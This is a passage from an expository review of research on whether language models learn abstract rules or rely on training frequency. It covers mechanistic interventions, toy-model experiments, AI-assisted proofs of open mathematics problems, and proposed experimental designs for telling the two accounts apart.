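To test the early heads, Yang and colleagues compared prompts in which the same word had different roles. The last word is "pen" in both "pen cup pen" and "cup pen pen", but it repeats the first word in one and the second word in the other. When they copied the heads' output at that word from one prompt into the other, the model's prediction shifted towards the answer for the pattern the output came from. The word was the same in both prompts, so the output must have carried its role. Disabling the most important heads of any of the three types quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When the researchers started with the least important heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same result.

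The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the output of the early and middle heads also retained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why a problem's content affects how language models reason. The interventions used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so they provide little evidence about its errors. They also cannot show what in the training text produced the heads.

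### Changing the variety of the training data

Much smaller models can learn such patterns too. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a model with two layers can learn an abstract pattern and continue it. Li and Webb investigated which training conditions produce the mechanism. They trained models with the design of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and about 90 million parameters, on prompts with one complete example and the first two items of another. With numbers standing for arbitrary tokens, the two rules work like this:

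| Rule | Complete example | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 7 3 7 | 5 9 | 5 |
| ABB | 7 3 3 | 5 9 | 9 |

The models developed symbol abstraction heads in an early layer, but not the other two types of head that Llama has. Instead, they applied the rule to the unfinished example by gradually rotating the internal representation of its two tokens until the correct token was in position to become the output.

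Li and Webb then used a causal intervention to check whether a model represented the rule separately from the tokens. They averaged the hidden state at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. Averaging cancels out what is specific to any one token and leaves a vector for each role, $\hat e_A$ and $\hat e_B$. On a new ABA prompt, they replaced the hidden state $z$ at the third token with

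$$z-\hat e_A+\hat e_B$$

in every layer at once. The prompt still reads 7 3 7, 5 9, but a model that uses the role should now answer 9 instead of 5. The flip rate is the percentage of test prompts on which the model gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires.

They measured it when each model first reached 95% accuracy. The table also shows how many different complete examples each vocabulary allows, and how often each would appear on average in the 2 million training prompts:

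| Tokens in vocabulary | Possible examples | Average appearances of each | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,900 | 408 | 0% |
| 100 | 19,800 | 101 | 5% |
| 500 | 499,000 | 4 | close to 100% |
| 10,000 | about 200 million | 0.01 | close to 100% |

The amount of training data was the same throughout, so a larger vocabulary made each item rarer. The models showed the clearest signs of a rule when individual items were rare and varied, as the calculation with tables and rules would suggest. A model could store which rule each of 4,900 examples follows, but not for 200 million. But Li and Webb did not find an actual table in the models with small vocabularies. They describe the early solution more loosely, as based on simple token statistics.

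A high flip rate is good evidence that a role representation affects the answer, because the tokens in the prompt stay the same. A low flip rate is weaker evidence against a rule, because a model might compare the tokens at the end of the prompt, where a change at the third token would not interfere.

The number of training prompts also mattered. With a vocabulary of 10,000, the flip rate was near 0% after training on 200 different prompts and reached 100% with 100,000. Models trained on too few prompts learned those prompts but failed on new ones. Task frequency can therefore determine whether a model learns a rule at all, so accuracy could rise with frequency across tasks even if the model solves the common ones by applying rules.

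With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, replacing the two rules with ten raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. The new rules were patterns of five tokens instead of three, such as ABABA and ABCBB. Three of the ten used three distinct tokens rather than two. The ten rules allow about 3 million different examples, compared with 19,800 for the original two. The improvement could therefore come from the greater variety of examples, the longer patterns or the number of rules.

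### A shortcut and its reversal

Li and Webb also gave some models an easy way to answer without comparing tokens. During training, they restricted some tokens to one role, half to A and half to B. If every token has a fixed role, the third token is enough to identify the rule. The model can learn to answer with the first token of the unfinished example if the third token is an A token, and with the second if it is a B token.

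The flip rate fell from 98% when no tokens had a fixed role to near 0% when all of them did. The 5% above also came from models trained without fixed roles, so the 98% presumably reflects a larger vocabulary or longer training. All the models still scored close to 100% on new prompts that kept the roles from training, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them.

A test with the roles reversed did distinguish the shortcut from the rule. Tokens that had always been A in training now appeared as B, and vice versa, so the shortcut gave the wrong answer while the rule still worked. With a vocabulary of 100, models passed if they were trained without fixed roles and failed if all roles were fixed. With larger vocabularies, models passed even when every token had a fixed role in training.

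Description length may explain the difference. The shortcut requires one stored bit per token, to record whether the token is an A or a B. That is 100 bits for a vocabulary of 100 and 10,000 bits for a vocabulary of 10,000, whereas the rule has the same length for both.

### A late switch

The models with vocabularies of 50 and 100 later changed their solution. When Li and Webb continued training long after the models had learned the task, the flip rate rose sharply. With a vocabulary of 50, the rise took about 6.5 times as many training steps as reaching 95% accuracy.

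The change resembles grokking, a pattern that Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then begins to solve new ones long after its training accuracy has reached its maximum. Unlike those networks, the models here could already solve new prompts before the switch, and their accuracy stayed high while the mechanism changed. Two models with the same test score could therefore be at different stages.

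A much smaller model, with two layers and about half a million parameters, had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it reached 95% accuracy on the vocabulary of 50. It needed more steps than the larger model to learn the task, but it seemed to skip the statistical stage. Li and Webb suggest that it had no room for the statistical solution. This fits the idea that limited storage favours short descriptions, though the small model also had fewer layers, which may have ruled out that solution for another reason.

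They attribute the larger model's switch to pressure towards a compressed solution, but they did not measure compression. They also trained without weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters that would have been an obvious source of such pressure. The results show that the switch happens but do not identify its cause.

### Networks without attention

Attention compares tokens with one another, so it is well suited to detecting that the third word repeats the first. This built-in advantage might partly explain why transformers, the standard design for language models, learn such rules. Li and Webb tested this by removing features of the design one at a time. With a vocabulary of 10,000, two of the altered models still had a flip rate of 100%, and a third averaged about 90%.

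They then trained a plain multilayer network without attention. It received the whole prompt as one long list of numbers and passed it through four hidden layers. The flip rate was 100% in all five runs, though the network needed about 40,000 steps to learn the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Fixed roles lowered its flip rate in the same way. Because the plain network has no separate hidden state for each token, the researchers had to add the role vector to the entire hidden state. This intervention was less precise than the one in the transformer, so the flips do not show that the role is stored at the third token.

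This plain network is similar to those in Marcus's argument, and with a vocabulary of 10,000 it passed the reversed-role test perfectly. It handled tokens in positions where they had never appeared in training, much as a person answers 11111 after seeing only even numbers. But it represents each token by the same 64 numbers in every position, while Marcus's networks had a separate input for each digit. He noted that the boundary of the training space depends on how a network represents its inputs, so a familiar token in a new position may lie outside that space under his representation and inside it under this one.

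Every test token had also appeared in training. The result is therefore evidence that a plain network can learn to treat familiar items as interchangeable, but it does not show that such a network can extend a rule to entirely new items, as the infants did.

Li and Webb found similar results on a task with a different structure. After a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model has to answer "tall". They replaced the names and adjectives with arbitrary tokens, then swapped the models' internal labels for the first and second pairs. The swap flipped the answer 100% of the time in both the transformer and the plain network when tokens had no fixed roles. In the transformer, this fell to 44% when every token appeared only as a name or only as an adjective.

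### True and false rules at equal frequency

Every training example in these experiments was correct, but web text contains mistakes and contradictions, so a model may encounter two competing answers to the same problem. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether a model favours the answer that follows a compact rule when both answers are equally common.

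The training data had 5,000 problems in arithmetic and algebra, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the errors were random, such as simplifying $6x+15-4x$ to $2x+11$. In the other, they followed a consistent false rule, such as $a(b+c)=ab+c$. Random errors take more bits to store. If each problem has a dozen equally likely errors, recording which one occurred takes about 3.6 bits per problem, or about 18,000 bits for all 5,000. A consistent false rule may take no more bits to store than the true one. An ideal learner should therefore favour the correct answer over random errors but not over consistent ones.

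Measuring such a preference is harder than it seems. Suppose a model only reproduces the frequencies in its data, and the error can take ten forms. It gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error 5%. The correct answer then beats any single error by ten to one, though the model has no preference for correct answers as a group. Krestnikov avoided this by adding up the probabilities of all possible errors:

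$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50%, however many errors are possible. These are the shares of the correct answer for four model sizes:

| Parameters | Random errors | Consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
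| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The correct answer had an advantage over random errors only in the largest of these models. On another set of problems, the advantage appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more and was about as large, at 59.4% for the largest model. Small models also spread probability over errors that never occurred in training, so the low figures in the first column do not show a preference for errors. The consistent false rule did about as well as the correct answer at every model size, and its slight lead in the table mostly disappeared when Krestnikov compared answers of equal length.

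When the false rule was more common than the true one, the smallest model usually gave the false answer the higher probability. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. When the errors were random instead, the 86-million-parameter model favored the correct answer more than its frequency would predict. With four random errors and one correct solution per problem, the correct answer had a share of 36%, compared with the 20% that matching frequencies would give.

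These results separate the effect of frequency from that of regularity, but they do not establish compression as the cause. An earlier version of the paper claimed that models favor the true rule more strongly when the false rule is longer. Krestnikov tested this with false rules that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. In the largest of the four models, the share of the correct answer did not rise with the length of the false rule. It was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. The current version withdraws the claim and treats compression only as the motivation for the experiments. The 55.6% is also an exception to the main result, because the model slightly favored the correct answer even though the false rule was consistent.

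The predictability of the error seems to matter more than the length of the false rule. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct answer had a share of about 55% against random errors. The share fell to about 44% when a visible digit in the problem determined the error. Even then, the correct answer was more probable than that error, so the drop may only reflect lower confidence in the correct answer.

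If a model has learned two rules and nothing in the input shows which one applies, it should follow the more common one. Frequency can therefore affect which rule a model uses even when it has learned both. This may be why GPT-4 gave base 10 answers to base 9 sums, but the prompt named the base, and a reliable system would have used that information.

### From toy tasks to web text

The small models were trained on a single task millions of times. A language model learns many tasks with the same parameters, and each task is a tiny part of its training text. The vocabulary size of 500, at which the small models learned the rule promptly, is therefore not a general threshold. Even in the small models, it depended on the number of prompts and the size of the network.

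A large language model's size could make shortcuts more or less likely. More parameters leave more room for them, which may be why the 12-layer model kept its first solution for so long. But a large model also has far more text to fit, so it may have little room to spare for each task. Li and Webb say it is unclear how mixed data and the later stages of training would affect the late switch, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. The heads in Llama show that training on ordinary text can produce a mechanism of this type, at least for simple patterns. The small models developed only one of Llama's three types of head, so their training conditions explain only part of the mechanism.

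The results from small models suggest where a large model's rules might stop applying. The small models learned to treat tokens as interchangeable when the tokens varied enough, and often relied on particular tokens when they did not. Messages in shift ciphers vary widely, but most examples on the web use a few familiar shifts. This could explain why GPT-4 seemed to have a rule for shift 13 that worked for any letter but did not extend to other shifts. Sums on the web likewise vary in their numbers but rarely use a base other than 10. However, no experiment described here has varied the number of shifts or bases in a language model's training while keeping the total number of examples fixed.

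## Unsolved mathematics and unfamiliar games

A problem that nobody has solved has no published answer for a model to remember. The methods in a solution may still be familiar, so it matters what exactly is new about a success. There are four possibilities:

- A new item is a fresh instance of a familiar type, such as a school problem with different numbers.
- A new combination puts known methods together for a purpose nobody had used them for.
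- A new method is a technique that earlier work does not contain.
- A new kind of task has rules or goals that the solver has never met.

GSM-Symbolic tested new items, whereas open problems in mathematics can require new combinations or new methods. It is often hard to tell which. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to existing methods, and that experts can take a long time to recognise this.

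### Points at distance one

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased general-purpose reasoning model had solved the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to determine how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart.

Erdős started from a square grid. If neighbouring points are 1 apart, a point far from the edges has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$, because 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$. Shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ turns all these distances into 1. Some larger numbers are the sum of two squares in many more ways, and using a well-chosen one in place of 65 gives a grid of $n$ points about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs at distance 1, where $c$ is a constant. The term $c/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, but the model proved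 that some have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for a fixed $\delta$ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

The proof extends Erdős's idea. Grid points correspond to the numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from more complicated systems, called number fields. Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used ever larger number systems. To show that suitable systems exist, the model used infinite class field towers, a well-known construction in algebraic number theory.

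*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a simplified proof and comments by nine mathematicians. They trace the crucial ideas to earlier work, and note that others had used the same towers to construct error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. They describe letting the number systems grow without limit as a new ingredient. The proof is therefore mainly a new combination of known ideas, but not an obvious one. Sawin explains that the natural first attempt uses a single number system, and that every choice of system gives Erdős's old bound, so the result gives no hint to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using larger and larger systems, but he found the idea too daunting to pursue.

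The nine differ over how much credit the model deserves. Arul Shankar thinks current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample in similar time if someone had asked them to look for one. Most experts believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to look.

The model used a weaker version of the argument behind a published theorem, so part of its proof needed a more delicate calculation than the theorem would have required. This is some evidence against simple copying, since a model that just reproduced the closest published result would have had the stronger version. But the model may also have recalled the argument imperfectly.

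### Measuring a proof by its hints

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take $k$ bits and the reconstruction takes time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k+t$$

because an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. Twenty bits of hints correspond to about a million possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" takes one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof, though Gowers would count it as more because the advice was so surprising. He guesses that the hints for the unit distance proof are fairly short in total, and that the 2010s proof of a related Erdős conjecture by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would need many more.

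A model that has learned many techniques and can keep trying them has an advantage on problems with short hints, because it could find the right combination partly by trial and error. To finish the proof, it must also apply each technique correctly in a setting where nobody has used it before. Recalling how the technique usually appears in print would not be enough unless the new setting required almost the same steps.

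### Counting the failures

It is hard to tell from announcements of solved problems how often models fail. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore tested models on a fixed set of 68 open conjectures, which Thomas Bloom chose in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

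Adamczewski and Bloom report that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Further attempts with Astra, many of them with larger budgets, brought its total to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 3 |
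| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of $n$ such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this by showing that, for every positive fraction, some set of $n$ such numbers has a largest member below that fraction of $2^n$.

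The different arguments for problems 74 and 126 suggest that Astra was not repeating a single remembered proof. But Adamczewski and Bloom call their comparison of the arguments superficial, and a model that retrieved and blended techniques could also produce several proofs. The failures are equally hard to interpret, because a model may find a proof but fail to write it in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

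By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). None of the models Epoch had evaluated could have learned these solutions in training, because their training data ended in June or earlier. Two successes in 68 attempts are too few to show whether the solved problems rely on more common techniques than the unsolved ones, but researchers could check this if the number of solved problems keeps growing.

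### Results from the autumn

OpenAI announced on 6 October that another unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the model was given 4,000 problems, so it solved about 9% of them. Only 127 of the solutions came with Lean code. OpenAI did not say which problems the model had failed to solve, so nobody outside the company can compare the successes with the failures.

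One of the October results was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the full hypothesis, written with the company's model Claude in 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two outside groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day. However, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) reports that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the statement in the code matches the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean cannot check this.

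This proof may contain a new method, but mathematicians do not know yet. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's proof of the weaker result, but his first impression of this later proof was that it used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to say whether it contained new theory or used existing techniques. Although Claude supplied several key steps, the proof is also poor evidence of what it can do alone, because Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood.

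A readable paper does not always show how a model proved something. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that the model may have found two different proofs. Anyone who judges the method's novelty from the paper may therefore be judging a different proof from the one Lean checked.

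### Shortcuts in puzzles and games

Reasoning models can also solve problems in ways the problem-setters did not intend. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that the models solved many analogy-like visual puzzles using "surface-level 'shortcuts'", as quoted in Quanta Magazine. Suppose the intended rule of a puzzle is to recolour the largest shape, and the largest shape in every example is also the leftmost. A solver that recolours the leftmost shape will be correct only if the largest shape in the test grid is also the leftmost.

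A puzzle is scored on one answer, which a wrong rule can produce by luck. A wrong rule is less likely to produce a valid mathematical proof, because a proof has to cover every case in the statement. Lean will reject an argument that works only for familiar cases. Mitchell's result is therefore a stronger reason to doubt high scores on puzzles than to doubt verified proofs. It is still relevant to how a model finds a proof, since the model could choose which technique to try by surface resemblance.

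The games in ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, are closer to a new kind of task. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games, but the best model in March scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's system for managing what the model keeps in its context.

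The two September scores come from the same model, so much of its trouble on the standard harness must have been in keeping track of a long game. Pencil and paper give similar help to a person who knows a method but loses track of the steps. The rise since March is harder to interpret because developers had known the format for six months and could have trained their models on similar games. Even if the individual games were new to Astra, the kind of task may not have been. A fairer test of how a model handles new tasks would use a format that its developers had never seen.

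### How training makes rare solutions common

The same difficulty affects every measure of frequency based on the web. When a model learned only from web text, counting examples of a task there gave a reasonable estimate of how often the task appeared in training. With reinforcement learning, the model also trains on its own solutions, so a calculation that appears a dozen times on the web could appear a million times in training.

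Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, show how this can work. They trained small networks to multiply a list of 50 numbers, each either 1 or −1. A fraction $p$ of the training examples gave a long solution, with the running product after each number. The rest gave only the final answer. Learning to produce the answer in one step is extremely hard for a network, while each step of the long solution is a single multiplication. The networks learned the long solutions and guessed whenever they wrote a short one. With outputs drawn according to their probabilities, their accuracy was

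$$p+\frac{1-p}{2}=\frac{1+p}{2}$$

which is 62.5% for $p=0.25$. But when the network always chose the most probable next token, accuracy was only 50%, no better than chance, unless $p$ was above about 1/3. The reason lies in its second token. A long solution always begins with the first number in the list, and a short answer equals that number half the time. After writing it, the network therefore gives the long solution a probability of

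$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This exceeds 1/2 only if $p$ exceeds 1/3. Below that, the network stops after one token. It has learned a correct procedure but doesn't use it, because worked solutions were too rare in its training text. A tester who saw only its most probable answers would wrongly conclude that it hadn't learned one.

Reinforcement learning changes the proportions. In the simplest version, the network writes many solutions and trains only on the correct ones. All of the long solutions survive, but only half of the short ones do, so the share of long solutions rises from $p$ to $2p/(1+p)$. In terms of odds, the ratio of long to short solutions doubles each round:

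| Round | Share of long solutions |
|---|---|
| Start | 5.0% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 17.4% |
| 3 | 29.6% |
| 4 | 45.7% |

After the fourth round, the share is above 1/3 and the network's most probable output is the full solution. Starting from a share of one in a thousand would take only nine rounds, provided the network had already learned the long solutions properly. In the experiments with $p=0.25$, networks that were still at chance after about 5 million examples reached 100% accuracy within a few rounds of reinforcement learning, and their answers grew from 1 token to 50.

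Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar pattern in harder tasks. When a quarter of the examples showed the school method for multiplying five-digit numbers, reinforcement learning could raise accuracy from about 0% to 100%. They also trained Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K problems, only 5% of which included the worked steps. Reinforcement learning quickly made the model as accurate as one trained with the steps for every problem. The model then improved further, and its solutions no longer resembled those in the GSM8K training set, perhaps because it was drawing on its earlier training.

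The mechanism amplifies solutions that a model already produces occasionally. Doubling the odds of a long solution has no effect if the model never produces one. Frequency in training therefore still matters, but it may no longer be possible to infer it from frequency on the web. For example, o1's nearly equal scores on common and rare ciphers could come from a rule that works for any shift or from training on every shift. Web counts can't be used to tell which explanation is right, and only the developers know what the model was trained on.

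### Bubeck and Kambhampati on the same successes

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI considers the unit distance proof a clear case of reasoning. He told Quanta Magazine that the model did not need Lean to check its work, and that anyone can read its chain of thought. But the version OpenAI published is a summary that two people rewrote with another model's help. The summary can show which ideas came up, but it is weak evidence that the model found the proof by following the steps it describes.

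Kambhampati attributes the same progress to approximate retrieval, helped by checking. Proofs and programs are either right or wrong, so developers can give a model many worked examples and clear rewards, and a person or a program can verify its output. He and Mitchell also point out that many systems run inside ordinary software that guides and checks them. This applies to Astra's Erdős solutions, which it developed with access to Lean, but not to the unit distance proof as Bubeck describes it.

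The task of multiplying 50 signs shows that more examples and better rewards do not by themselves favour retrieval. There are about $10^{15}$ possible lists of signs, and the networks had trained on only about 5 million examples before reinforcement learning began, so nearly every test list was new to them. Reinforcement learning had made a general procedure common, and the networks applied it to these new lists. It is unclear whether the same happens in research mathematics, because a proof draws on many procedures and nobody has counted how often a large model practised each one.

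Kambhampati's reading would gain support if models mostly solved problems whose techniques already appear together in the literature and failed on others that need equally short hints, or if they wrote mostly invalid proofs and succeeded only because a checker discarded them. Bubeck's reading would gain support if models needed only a few attempts and no checker to find proofs that combine techniques from fields that no training document connects. A new method in the Riemann proof would also support his reading if Claude, not Alpöge, contributed it. Developers could test the role of the literature more directly by retraining a model without the papers that apply class field towers outside number theory, then checking whether it still finds the link to points in the plane. Kandpal and colleagues similarly deleted documents to find out which facts a model depended on.

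## Observations that would separate the two accounts

The dispute between Kambhampati and Bubeck would be easier to settle if researchers could vary how often a model practised a technique separately from the difficulty of the task. A crossed design does this by testing every combination of the two factors. For example, an experimenter could train a model on chains of made-up instructions, half with 5 steps and half with 25, and show some chains of each length thousands of times and others only once or twice.

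Suppose four systems take this test:

- A table of answers recalls 80% of the common ones and 10% of the rare ones.
- A noisy rule-follower gets each step right 98% of the time.
- A mixture looks for a stored answer and applies the rule if it finds none.
- An uneven rule-follower has no stored answers, but gets each step right 99% of the time on common chains and 97% on rare ones.

Their accuracies, in per cent, would be roughly:

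| System | Common, easy | Common, hard | Rare, easy | Rare, hard | Frequency effect | Difficulty effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | 80 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy rule | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Mixture | 98 | 92 | 91 | 64 | 17.5 | 16.5 | 21 |
| Uneven rule | 95 | 78 | 86 | 47 | 20 | 28 | 22 |

The frequency effect is the average advantage of common chains over rare ones, and the difficulty effect is the average advantage of easy chains over hard ones. The interaction is how many points larger the difficulty effect is on rare chains than on common ones. The mixture has a large interaction because it doesn't have to work through a chain when it has a stored answer.

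The uneven rule produces almost the same interaction without storing any answers, so four groups of items are not enough to tell these two systems apart. Longer chains would separate them. On common chains of 100 steps, the uneven rule would get only 37% right, while the mixture would still get 83%, because a stored answer does not become less reliable as the chain gets longer.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, came close to running such an experiment. They added two artificial tasks to Dolma, an open collection of training text. One was to compare two tokens by their place in a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition. The tasks appeared at frequencies from about 1,000 items per training batch to one item in every ten batches. The researchers kept half of the 10,000 possible items in each task for testing, and trained OLMo models with 4 million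 to 4 billion parameters. When a task was rare, only the larger models learned it.

They did not vary difficulty in these models, because they found the complexity of a natural task hard to define. They did vary it in a simpler network that learned several regression tasks at once. There, each task needs a set of features, and the value of a feature to the network is

$$u=\pi\lambda$$

where $\pi$ is the frequency of the task and $\lambda$ is how much of the task the feature explains. A network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ most valuable ones. A feature that explains 2% of a task making up a tenth of the training data is worth as much as one that explains 20% of a task making up a hundredth. Complex tasks spread over many features that each explain little, so a small network drops them for the same reason that it drops rare ones. A crossed design should therefore vary how common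 the items are within one task. If it compares whole tasks instead, a model may fail on the rare task because it never learned the rule, even if it applies rules to the common ones.

### Counting how common a task is

Researchers can fill the cells of a crossed design with natural tasks only if they can search the model's training text. They can do this for the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, and for the OLMo models, whose training text is published. A search program called infini-gram counts exact phrases in both collections. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that start there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. It finds each one by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 39 steps for the Pile. According to *Detectable Only Where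 It Is Confounded* (2026), a query takes about thirty milliseconds.

A phrase's frequency depends on the size of the collection as well as the raw count. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that the Pile's index has 383 billion tokens and Dolma v1.7's has 2.6 trillion, so a phrase that occurs 1,000 times in each is nearly seven times as frequent in the Pile. According to the same paper, Dolma v1.7 only approximates the text OLMo 2 was trained on. *The COUNT* (2026) provides counts of short phrases from all of Dolma 3, a newer collection.

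Exact counts are also too low. Infini-gram misses a copy of a sentence if a curly quotation mark or a line break in a different place changes its tokens. Its index for OLMo 2 also leaves out the text from a short final stage of training. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced the first problem by adding up the counts for all of a country's names, such as "U.S.A." and "United States". They also counted only the text that a model had read by the time they tested it.

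Even exact word counts would not show how often a model met a task in training. The number 24, for example, occurs in dates, prices and addresses, none of which teach multiplication. Word counts can still predict scores well. Kim and colleagues trained models with 3.36 billion parameters on three collections of web text and compared the word frequencies of each collection with those of eight benchmarks. On every benchmark, the closer the match, the higher the score. Shuffling all the words in a collection would destroy every worked example but leave this match unchanged, so the link between word frequency and accuracy must depend on something that usually accompanies the words, such as subject matter.

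Phrase counts have a similar problem, because writers can set out the same task in many ways. A lesson on base 9 may never use the phrase "base 9", and the phrase may appear on pages with no arithmetic. Researchers could search for several typical phrasings and read a sample of the results. If a search finds 10,000 passages and 30 of the 200 they read are real examples, they would estimate that the search found 1,500 real examples. This estimate still leaves out examples phrased in ways the researchers didn't search for.

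Huang and colleagues avoided the need to search the training text by adding an artificial task to it. Their results also show that learning depends on how examples are spaced as well as on their overall frequency. They gave some models one item in every batch and others 100 items in every hundredth batch. The overall frequency was the same, but the models with the long gaps learned the task less well. Models may therefore learn a task better when it appears steadily across the web than when it appears just as often but in a few large bursts.

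### Six observations

Once researchers know how common a task is, they can compare the predictions of the compression account with those of the rule account, which allows for occasional errors:

| Observation | Compression account | Rule account |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on matched variants | Higher on the common one | Equal |
| More steps at equal frequency | Little change | Steady decline |
| Wrong answers | Familiar answers | Near misses, such as one wrong step |
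| One statement of a new rule | Little use without examples | Works at once |
| Inputs longer than those in training | Sudden failure | Decline at the rate seen on shorter inputs |
| Changing a variable inside the model | Answer changes only for familiar values, if at all | Answer changes to match, for any value |

**Matched variants.** Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, asked models whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables would satisfy it. Some formulas stated that more pigeons than holes can each have a hole to themselves, which is impossible. Verma renumbered the variables and shuffled the order of the parts, which doesn't change the length of the shortest proof. Llama 3.3 judged all five formulas correctly in their standard layout but only 6.7% of the altered versions. Llama 4 Maverick's scores differed by less than 7 points only because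 it got none of the standard formulas right. Shuffling may also make a formula harder to read, so unfamiliarity may not explain all of Llama 3.3's drop in accuracy.

Models that answer without a chain of thought do worse on problems that need more reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about −0.7 between these models' accuracy and the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini used. This decline looks like noise building up over steps. But models can also use more tokens on rare task variants, as o1 did with acronyms, so the correlation could partly reflect frequency.

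The experimenter must also count the steps of the procedure the model itself uses. Verma compared two types of formula that look alike, one of which is much harder for a conventional solver, which ran into up to 51 times as many dead ends on it. Two models did better on the easier type, by 20 and 17 points, and a third did better on the harder type, by 32. These models may have used a different procedure from the solver's, or none. Five of the six scores were below the 50% expected from guessing, largely because the models tended to answer that a formula could be satisfied.

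**Direction of errors.** Chan and colleagues asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about three times as often in OLMo 2's training text, but Brazil is about fifteen times as large. A model that picks the more familiar name will answer "France". They used a regression to find what best predicted a model's choice:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log\frac{\text{mentions}_1}{\text{mentions}_2}+\beta_2\log\frac{\text{value}_1}{\text{value}_2}$$

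Every pair appeared in both orders, so $\beta_0$ measures a preference for the first or last name.

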